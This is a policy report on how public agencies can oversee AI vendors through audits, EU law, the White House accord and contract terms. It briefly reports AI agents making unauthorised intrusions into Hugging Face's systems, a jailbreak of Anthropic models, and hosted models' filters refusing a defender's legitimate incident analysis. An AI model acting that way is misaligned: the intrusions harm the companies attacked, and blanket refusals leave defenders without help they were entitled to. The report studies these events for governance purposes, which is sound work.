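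The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices might carry trade secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having the company's employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators based at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures address the worry fairly directly. Control over the report is harder to justify on the same grounds, because it would also let a company remove criticism that contained no secrets. But another person told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. For instance, an unusual training method could be both valuable to a competitor and the reason a model deceives its users.

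Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms as they learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators could say when the cuts were substantial.

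Approval makes the evaluator's independence depend on the company's goodwill, at least for its first reports. OpenAI's practice, as described, is less restrictive. An investigation published in August is an example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined how OpenAI's agents had taken unauthorised actions against the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than 1,000 logs of the agents' work. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented on it.

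Changing a report's emphasis can matter as much as deleting material, because readers may never reach a finding moved from the first page to the fortieth. But the investigators disclosed these changes and stated that, apart from cuts they identified, nothing relevant to their conclusions was missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a similar statement about its work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a statement lets a company keep its secrets while readers learn whether the missing material would have changed the result. The agency should look for this statement in any audit of its vendor, and treat a report without one more cautiously.

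Critical findings do reach the public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic still gave six METR employees equipment, desks and the use of internal tools in October, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company kept the right to require the removal of some sensitive findings. METR has since published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

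A company can also avoid an unwelcome report by refusing the evaluator access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. Yet the institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November, so Anthropic was able to provide access, whatever its reasons for withholding it in September. While access remains voluntary, an evaluator has to consider whether a harsh report will lead the company to refuse it access next time.

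### Secrets, safeguards, liability and cost

Trade secrecy is a strong reason for keeping weights private, because a rival that obtained them could run the model without paying to develop it. The vendor also has some reason to hold back full reasoning text, since a competitor could train its own model to imitate it. But this reason does not apply to everything in the table. Signed records and audits inside a secure enclave need not reveal the weights, and the date a filter changed would be of little use to a competitor. When a vendor cites trade secrets, the agency should ask what a rival could learn from the specific item requested.

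Vendors can also object that a customer with the weights could remove safeguards that protect other people. The benefits agency does not want to make weapons, but someone could steal its copy. This is a good reason to withhold the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, but a weaker reason to refuse every kind of fine-tuning, because the vendor can inspect the training examples and keep its filters running. OpenAI let any organisation start fine-tuning until May 2026, so it evidently considered the risk manageable for the models it offered. The objection does not apply to attestation, because proving which model ran does not change the model.

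Disclosure can expose a company to lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A company that lists its training sources helps rights holders decide whether to sue, which may partly explain why training data has been one of the areas companies are most secretive about in every edition of the index. A promise to a customer also creates liability, since a fault like Anthropic's misrouted requests could cause the vendor to break it before anyone there noticed. The agency can test whether liability is the obstacle by offering to limit the damages it could claim. If the vendor still refuses, it probably has another reason.

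Cost is easier to check because there are figures for it. Suppose the agency pays two cents for each letter, or $20,000 a year. Pogorelec puts the processor time for proving at 70 to 95 times the normal amount. If FlashProve, the prototype from Anthropic, could handle whole letters and the price rose in line with processor time, proving every letter would cost between $1.4 million and $1.9 million a year. Proving only 50 disputed letters would cost less than $100. Cost is therefore a good reason not to prove every letter, but a poor reason to refuse to prove any or to refuse to use enclaves, which are far cheaper.

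A government may also forbid a vendor from sharing a model or from continuing to serve a customer. The vendor can usually name the order or law, so the agency should ask for it. Privacy law can also limit an audit. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a model's training. An auditor checking whether the vendor treats the agency's requests differently from other customers' might have to use anonymised records, which would make some differences harder to find.

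### Whether competition would supply these powers

If customers want these powers and some vendors can provide them, competition ought to make them more widely available. The index offers some support for this. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. On questions about how they built their models, the four business-focused companies averaged around five times as many points as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM.

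Business customers have practical reasons to ask vendors about their models. A bank's lawyers want to know whether the training data could expose the bank to a copyright claim, and its regulator may want to see a risk assessment that the bank cannot complete without the vendor's help. A single contract can be large enough to justify the vendor's work in answering. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use is more likely to compare the answers and the price, and has nobody to send such questions to.

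But the pattern depends on very few companies. Amazon, the fourth business-focused company, belonged to a middle group that averaged 36. Unlike the leading vendors, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also don't sell any of the strongest general models, so they may have less to lose by revealing their methods and more to gain from standing out. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle too, and suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. They also expect no improvement from market forces on many of the topics companies are most secretive about.

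Vendors withhold these powers partly because the buyer is often not the person who benefits from them. A claimant gains most from proof of which model wrote her letter, but the agency chooses the vendor, and a signed record might help her win a case against the agency. An official comparing two bids could reasonably prefer the cheaper one without the record. Even an official who wanted the record would have little bargaining power, because a large vendor is unlikely to redesign its service for a customer that pays $20,000 a year. Agencies could gain bargaining power by buying together.

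With audits, the problem is getting customers to share the cost. Suppose a thorough examination of a hosted model costs $2 million and the model has 1,000 large customers. At $2,000 each it would be good value, but once the report is public, every customer can read it without having paid. The simplest solution is for the vendor to pay and include the cost in its prices, but this gives the vendor influence over its examiner. Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to The Next Web's headline on the deal, which Stan links to, Anthropic's own announcement said this was not how it should work.

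Competition also makes secrets more valuable. The dispute over publication arose from the fear that evaluators would carry information to a rival, and a company with no serious rivals would have less reason for that fear. More vendors would therefore give the agency more choice, but would not necessarily make any of them more open about training methods.

Vendors are most likely to compete over powers that a buyer notices, wants for itself and can pay for separately. Examples are longer support for a fixed version and the signed evidence that Cohere and Tinfoil sell. Having paying customers does not guarantee that a vendor will keep selling such a power. OpenAI decided to close its fine-tuning service while customers were still paying for it.

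## What law and contracts can require of a vendor

A vendor can usually stop selling a feature unless a law or contract requires it to continue, which is why OpenAI could close its fine-tuning service to paying customers. A law can impose the same duty on every vendor. A contract binds only those who sign it, but it can address one customer's particular problem, such as wrong deadlines in benefits letters.

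### What EU law gives a customer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the company that develops a general-purpose model from the businesses that build systems on it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the Act's documentation requirements for the developer. The developer must record how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. It must give this record, on request, to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. It must also write separate documents for businesses that intend to build the model into their systems.

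According to the law firm Steptoe (2024), these separate documents must give a business a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable the business to meet its own duties under the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12 Transparency Information Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (b)* lists the minimum contents, starting with the model's intended tasks, the developer's acceptable use rules and the release date. Developers of models under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply the documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

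If the benefits agency's own staff built the software that writes the letters, the agency probably counts as one of these businesses and can ask for the documents. If it bought a finished product, the seller gets the documents and the agency has to ask the seller for them. The documents could help an agency decide whether to buy. They could also affect how it uses the model. For instance, a statement that the model is unreliable on legal time limits would be a good reason to have ordinary software insert the deadline. The developer must keep the documents up to date, but this doesn't guarantee the agency any warning before the model changes.

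A customer that alters a model can take on the developer's duties. Patel, who writes a newsletter on how companies govern AI, warns in *How to Govern Externally Provided AI* that this can happen to a business that fine-tunes a model using extremely large amounts of computing power. Fine-tuning on 2,000 approved letters would use far less.

The customer also has duties if the system is "high-risk". The Act includes in this group systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so a model that decided claims would be high-risk. A model that only drafts letters about decisions staff have already made may not be. As adopted in 2024, Article 26 requires the customer to follow the instructions for use, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it works, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.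 The customer must also keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only those it controls, so this duty does not give the agency the vendor's record of which filters were running on 14 May.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, including those that assess benefit claims, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies that follow the EU's published standards will be presumed to comply, and the delay gives the standards bodies time to finish writing them. A three-year contract signed in January 2027 would run for about two years after the first date, so an agency that might one day let the model decide claims should provide for these duties in the contract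 now.

### What the regulator can see

Since 2 August 2026, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act has given the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself. The AI Office can use this power to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the information it has already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can fine a developer that refuses access.

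Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the weights, the source code and the machines that run the model, and lets the Commission inspect and modify the system's state while using it. The Commission may also get every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This would combine white-box access with much of outside-the-box access, and few outside auditors of a leading proprietary model have had comparable access.

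The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, much as an agency keeps some of its test cases secret from its vendor. The regulation also requires the Commission to check an expert's independence by considering whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the two have had contracts with each other in at least the previous 12 months.

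After an evaluation, the European Commission may use *Article 93* of the EU AI Act to ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. For this it needs only an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

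Little of this would help with the agency's letters. A wrong deadline in one country's benefits letters is serious for the claimants but hardly a systemic risk to the EU, so the Commission would have no obvious reason to demand a correction. An agency that counts as a business building on the model can complain if the developer breaks its duties under the Act, for example by failing to supply the documents. If the Commission then opens proceedings, it must hear the agency's views before closing them without a decision.

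| Who asks | What the developer of a general-purpose model must provide |
|---|---|
| A business that builds on the model | Documents on its abilities, limits, intended tasks and permitted uses |
| The AI Office or a national authority | The full technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results |
| The Commission, during an evaluation | Access suited to the purpose, up to the weights, source code and machines |
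| A claimant who received a letter | Nothing under these articles |

The regulator therefore gets access that the customer does not, and the customer may never see what the regulator finds. The experts must keep business secrets confidential. If the Commission prepares to fine the developer, the developer and its outside advisers can see the evidence in the file, but the regulation protects business secrets from wider disclosure. The agency might not learn that its model had failed until the Commission withdrew it.

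### The White House accord

The US federal government has asked the largest developers to arrange their own oversight. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text is one page long, with a second page for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models.

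The company first sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team then checks that these work and that someone fixes any problems the controls reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives all their reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

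The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. It had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could hire one on time and still have no report a year later.

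The best-known criticism comes from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. For instance, an auditing firm might assess controls it had helped to design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Another professional auditor also calls for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who would otherwise be undercut by cheaper, less careful ones.

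Both would gain from rules that favoured established firms, so their choice of remedy deserves some suspicion, particularly where it involves accreditation they already hold. But the gap they describe is real. A single page has little room for definitions, and Anthropic, one of the signatories, had already conceded much of the point. Eleven days before the signing, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) stated that there were no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them.

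That partnership shows what the missing definitions would have to settle. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it examines, accept no payment that depends on its findings, keep full editorial control, and disclose what access it had. To apply these conditions to Accenture, someone would have to find out what other business it does with Anthropic, and the accord does not require anyone to ask.

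Some companies have done more than hire a single firm. Anthropic decided to give METR's staff employee-like access and linked this decision to its pledge under the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. But these steps are voluntary, and a vendor that took none of them could still say it was keeping to the accord.

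The accord gives the agency no rights, because the agency is not a party to it. Microsoft and Amazon, through which many customers access these models, did not sign it either. The accord's practical value will be in the reports, if the companies release them. Before relying on a report, the agency should find out who wrote it, what business they do with the vendor, which controls they examined and which they left out. Even an excellent assessment of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may not cover how long the vendor keeps claimants' files.

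### Rules for what the US government buys

The federal government also makes rules for AI through its own contracts. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that in a January 2026 memo the defense secretary gave his department 180 days to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. This language is meant to remove restrictions on use set by the vendor rather than by law. The same demand also led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, then proposed a similar clause. The draft, as of March 2026, would have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

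A clause like that could help a benefits agency if a vendor's filter kept blocking letters on subjects such as a claimant's drug treatment. But the clause addresses refusals, and the agency's harder problem is a model that writes the letter and gets it wrong. Unrestricted use of a model does not by itself let a government examine or correct it.

The government's options when a vendor breaks a commitment depend on the type of agreement. Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. They also let the government end the work whenever it chooses or order changes to it, which is more power than a private customer has, though Tillipman notes that ending a contract does not address what has already happened. Reports suggest that many of the military AI deals are instead "other transactions", flexible agreements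 that fall outside those rules and give the parties only the protections they have negotiated.

Rules for buyers also fail if nobody can check them. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the January memo, objects that the memo makes "model objectivity" a primary standard for buying AI without defining it or giving contracting officers a way to judge whether a product meets it. The memo also treats testing and evaluation as obstacles that a new board can waive. Meanwhile, retirements and job cuts are shrinking the staff who would have to decide when a waiver is safe. Under these conditions, an official can copy a requirement for objectivity into a contract but can hardly tell whether the vendor has met it.

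### Terms for the agency's contract

The benefits agency can avoid this by stating in each term what evidence would show whether the vendor had kept it. The kinds of term it needs are well known. Bouzoukas's checklist for company boards, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, includes notice of changes, testing of changes before they reach customers, a way to return to the previous version, access to logs, independent validation and an exit plan. He would not consider a product ready to launch unless management could show, with evidence and within one business day of a significant change or incident, what changed, who was affected, and which controls worked or failed.

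The draft below turns such a list into promises about the letters. The last column estimates how likely a small buyer is to get each promise, based on what large vendors already offer.

| Term | Draft in plain words | Evidence that the vendor has complied | A small buyer's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of change | The vendor will give 30 days' written notice before it changes the weights, its added instructions, the filters or the way it runs the model. In an emergency it may act first and give notice within one working day. | Dated notices, which the agency compares with its own daily tests | Good for new versions, poor for filters and machines |
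| Fixed version | The agency may keep using the release it has tested until six months after the vendor announces its retirement. The vendor will not substitute another model without consent. | The model name in each answer, the daily tests and, if available, signed records | Good |
| Logs | For each letter, the vendor will record the release, filters and added instructions in force, keep the record for two years and supply it within five working days. | Records for ten letters that the agency picks at random each quarter | Poor; the agency should keep its own log |
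| Tests before updates | The vendor will run the old and new releases side by side for at least 30 days, and the agency will decide when to switch. | The agency's results on both releases | Good |
| Access for an auditor | Each year an independent auditor will check how the vendor stores, reads and deletes case files and whether it announced every change. The agency will receive the report, with any cuts marked. | The report, including its methods, scope and exclusions | Fair for a shared report, poor for an auditor of the agency's choice |
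| Correction | If the agency shows that a fault recurs, the vendor will stop it within two working days, by restoring an earlier release if necessary, and provide a lasting correction within 30 days. | The agency's acceptance test, including cases the vendor has not seen | Fair for restoring a release, poor for a lasting correction |
| Exit | The agency may leave without penalty if the vendor breaks these terms or can no longer supply the model. The vendor will continue the service for 90 days if the law allows, return the agency's data and then delete it. | A yearly rehearsal with another supplier or templates; an auditor's check of deletion | Good for leaving, fair for continued service |

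The agency should define "change" broadly. A contract that mentioned only new versions of the model would not have covered the three faults that degraded Anthropic's service in 2025, because the weights stayed the same. Anthropic also could not have given advance notice of those faults, because it did not know about them. The vendor should therefore also have to report, within a day of discovering it, any fault that may have affected the letters, and identify the affected requests as far as it can. Bouzoukas suggests agreeing beforehand on what counts as an emergency, such as an outage, a security flaw or a severe defect. Without a definition, a vendor could call any update an emergency.

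The agency should base the notice it requires on how long its tests take. Reading the 3,000 letters in the acceptance test would take three caseworkers about a week. If the new release fails, the agency has to rewrite its instructions and test again, which takes at least another week. Thirty days is enough for two rounds and some delay. The two weeks that OpenAI may give for preview models would barely be enough for one round, so the agency should not use a preview model for this work.

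### Corrections and remedies

Two time limits for correction are necessary because a vendor can often restore an old release much faster than it can repair a new one. If an update put a fault in one letter in 100, the agency would send about 27 faulty letters a day. The total would be about 55 if the vendor restored the old release within two days, but more than 800 if the agency waited 30 days for a repair, unless staff caught them before posting.

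Under the correction term, the vendor promises a result and chooses the method. It could add an instruction, adjust a filter or retrain the model, as long as the letters then pass the test. A promise to remove a false belief from the weights would be unwise for both sides, because direct edits are still unreliable and OpenAI has said that it could not correct a false date of birth. If the fault came from the agency's own instructions, the vendor should not have to pay for the repair. The agency can usually find the source of the fault by running the same cases on the old release with the same instructions. If the old release passes, the change of model is the likely cause.

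Patel recommends guaranteed performance figures with a fixed procedure for when the product falls short. These figures have to allow for chance. Suppose the vendor promises that 95 per cent of letters will be fully correct, and the agency checks a fresh random sample of 800 case files each time. A model that is correct exactly 95 per cent of the time would score below 95 per cent in roughly half of these tests, so a vendor that understands this will justifiably refuse a pass mark of 95 per cent. With a pass mark of 93.5 per cent, the same model would fail only about one test in 40.

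Refunds are a weak remedy when the service is cheap. If the agency pays $20,000 a year, a full refund for a bad month is about $1,700. Rereading that month's 83,000 letters, at two minutes each, would take almost 2,800 hours, so the refund would cover about 60 cents an hour. The vendor could hardly accept unlimited liability for a contract this small, so the agency should ask for help that reduces the work, above all a list of the letters the fault could have affected. If the vendor can show that the fault reached only requests sent to certain servers on three afternoons, staff may have to reread only a few hundred letters.

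The contract's promises must also bind the company that can keep them. Many customers get a model through a cloud platform or a contractor. Patel notes that the platform and the model's developer may each impose their own terms, which differ between models. Tillipman describes the same problem in defence, where a developer's model may be part of another contractor's product and the rights are spread over several agreements. A contractor that promises an agency 30 days' notice can't give it unless the developer gives the contractor at least as much. The agency should ask to see the part of the contractor's agreement with the developer that secures this notice, and should prefer a shorter period that the developer has accepted to a longer one that the contractor can't guarantee.

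For the audit term, the agency can borrow two provisions from the Commission's regulation that would be as useful in a contract as they are in law. The first is a ban on technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The second is a check on the auditor's contracts with the vendor over the previous 12 months, which would need an exception for the auditor's fee for this work. The agency should also secure permission to run its own tests, share them with an independent examiner and publish the results, since these permissions cost the vendor nothing and don't depend on a visit to its offices.

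### What a small buyer can win

A small buyer is most likely to get terms that commit the vendor to what it already does. Vendors commonly offer dated releases and notice before retiring them, but they can normally revise their published policies, so a contract can hold a vendor to the policy in force when the buyer signed. A buyer can also test a product before buying it, which requires no concession from the vendor. Patel thinks customers learn more from testing a product on their own work than from questionnaires, because a vendor fills in a questionnaire once and may change the product the following month.

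Other terms require the vendor to do something new, which it would rather do once for everyone. Fifty agencies that each spent $20,000 a year would together spend $1 million, and could present one set of terms instead of 50. Each agency's lawyers would not have to write their own terms, and agencies without technical staff could use terms that specialists had checked. But the group would have to agree on what it needs. An agency that uses the service to draft letters can tolerate a day without it, but an emergency hospital may not be able to.

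Before negotiating, the agency should decide which terms it can give up. For most purposes, it can use its own logs instead of the vendor's. A fixed version and the right to test a new one are harder to replace, because without them a model update could suddenly make the agency's audit useless. The right to leave is useful only if the agency has rehearsed leaving. Even then, a clause that promises 90 more days of service may be worthless if a regulator has withdrawn the model or the vendor has gone bankrupt.

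Patel warns that questionnaires, contract clauses and policies can create an impression of control while changing little in practice. For example, a vendor's signed promise to notify an agency does not help if the notices go to the mailbox of an official who has left. Each contract term therefore needs a named person at the agency who checks the evidence and knows what to do when it is missing.

### The case against regulation by contract

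Tillipman calls the American approach to military AI "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and neither side has to debate them in public or keep them when circumstances change. Her main example is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Days after announcing it, the company changed the agreement's surveillance terms in response to public anger, and its chief executive published the changes in a social media post. Under the new terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". The word "intentionally" may allow surveillance that is a by-product of another task. Outsiders have seen only parts of the agreement, so they cannot tell how much it protects them.

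She adds that even a well-drafted term usually works too late. If the government and the vendor read the law differently, the government acts on its own reading, and the dispute may take months or years to resolve. Technical controls may do better because they can block a use as it happens. OpenAI says it keeps control of its filters and monitoring in the Pentagon's deployment, though it is unclear whether these controls or the contract would prevail if the controls blocked something the contract allowed.

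In the benefits agency's case, the claimant has the most to lose from a wrong deadline, but she is not a party to the contract and may not be able to enforce it. The agency could agree to weaker terms next year to save money without her knowing. A few lines of ordinary software that put the right deadline in every letter would also help her more than a clause requiring correction within two days.

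But the agency's position differs from the Pentagon's in one important way. In Tillipman's examples, the contract is supposed to limit what the government may do, and the government is usually the first to decide what the limit means. Claimants' rights, including the time they have to appeal, come from the law rather than the agency's contract, and a court or tribunal can enforce them against the agency whatever the vendor has promised. The contract only helps the agency get what it needs to obey the law.

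Public rules also move slowly and leave out much of what one customer needs. The EU adopted its duties for high-risk systems in 2024 and will not apply the first of them until December 2027. No legislature is likely to specify how a model should distinguish the deadline for appeals from the deadline for sending in documents, but the agency can put that in an acceptance test this month. Contracts are therefore a reasonable way to settle such details, provided that the agency publishes the terms that affect claimants and reports when the vendor breaks them. Leaving contracts to decide whether anyone independent may examine the vendor's model would work poorly, because the customers with the least bargaining power would get the least protection.

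Legislators could best use public rules to require what every customer needs but few can negotiate alone. These requirements include an independent audit that all customers can read, minimum standards for the auditor, records that a court can obtain, and advance notice of changes to filters. Giving this notice to all customers would cost a vendor little more than giving it to one.

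## How dependence on a vendor goes wrong

A contract protects a customer only if the vendor is free to keep its promises and the customer foresaw what it would need. In 2026, customers of large vendors found that either condition can fail. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack on its systems, and a government order cut users off from two new models. The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed over how the military could use Claude, and their lawsuits produced unusually detailed evidence about what a vendor can still do to a model after handing it over.

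### Hugging Face and the blocked records

In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to know which ones had done real damage, which were decoys, and which passwords and keys the agents had touched. At a minute per event, one person would have needed about 280 hours to read the log. The staff decided to have AI models read it, starting with leading hosted ones.

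The vendors' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the log contained many real attack commands and a lot of harmful code, and that the filters could not distinguish between an attacker and someone responding to an attack. Vendors block such material because an analysis that helps a defender could also help someone plan another break-in. An ordinary request doesn't prove who owns the systems in the log, and if a vendor believed everyone who claimed to be a defender, it would soon be helping attackers who made the same claim.

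Only the vendors could lift the block. Hugging Face could see that its requests had failed, but it could not change the rule. It did not yet know which model had driven the attack, though no usage policy had held that model back. (METR and Redwood Research's report on OpenAI's agents came out in August.)

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen passwords left the company. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it was sharing what happened with the vendors. It advises other defenders to choose and check, before an attack, a capable model they can run themselves.

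That was easier for Hugging Face than it would be for most customers, because it already had the machines and the expertise. The benefits agency's security staff could start with a much cheaper test, sending the hosted model the records of an old or simulated attack to see whether it refuses. If it does, they have time to ask the vendor for an exception or find another model.

A vendor can often solve the problem when nobody is in a hurry. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling in one of the Pentagon cases, describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Nothing in the court's record suggests that the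 agency was unhappy with the result.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Customers can also lose special access. In early June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to organisations it had vetted, and Claude Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards, to everyone else. Late on Friday 12 June it shut down access to both, after the US government placed export controls on them. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that Amazon had alerted the government. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and also sells access to Claude.

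*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the government ordered a halt to foreign use. But Masnick describes Anthropic shutting down the models, not just its foreign accounts. A vendor that cannot quickly tell which users are foreign must either break such an order or cut everyone off.

The models had been on sale for only about a week, so no customer could have had more than a few days' notice. A promise of six months' notice would not have helped, because vendors make exceptions for legal compliance. Customers could not have predicted the suspension by testing the models, which were working as before. The government had the power to stop them, and the events that led to its order took place between other companies and officials.

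The obvious fallback for customers was an older Claude model such as Opus 4.8, because the order covered only the two new models. Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

The benefits agency would have to send about 52,000 letters in 19 days. If it had switched all of them to Fable 5 the week it was released, it would have had to go back to the old model at once or write the letters from templates. But if its contract let it run the old and new models side by side for 30 days, and it had done so, the old model would still have been writing the letters on 12 June, and the agency would have lost only about a week of test results.

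The agency also needs a second model that has already passed its acceptance test, with instructions written for it, in case the government suspends a model the agency has used for a year. A side-by-side trial would not help then. In June a second model from the same vendor would have been enough. A few months earlier, US federal agencies would have needed one from a different vendor, because the president told them to stop using everything Anthropic made.

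### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) used Claude Gov, a set of versions that Anthropic made for national security work and supplied through partner companies. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

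In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later ordered the same condition for all the Department's AI contracts. The Department held that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the military does. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very grave.

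The Department also had a practical objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. If that is what they proposed, the objection is strong, because a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that this was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and the California court noted that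 Michael had not identified anything the company did to stop the use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

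Agencies that had no part in the argument lost Claude much faster. According to the California court, the General Services Administration announced an immediate suspension of all Anthropic models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", steps that would have been more useful before the order.

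Private companies were unsure what business they could still do with Anthropic. Hegseth had posted that military contractors could do none, even if it was unrelated to defence, though the government later conceded that no law supported this. *A statement from Dario Amodei*, the company's chief executive, told customers that the formal designation affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department. More than 100 business customers still contacted Anthropic with worries. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

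A tested model from a second vendor would have helped all of these customers, and also the Pentagon, which had built Claude into its systems before agreeing with Anthropic on how it could use the model. A right to edit or audit Claude would not have resolved the argument over the two prohibited uses. The prohibitions were contract terms, and the California court accepted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

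### What a vendor can do to a delivered model

The Department based its formal case on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also feared "drift", meaning that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and described Claude as a black box that could contain hidden biases or back doors.

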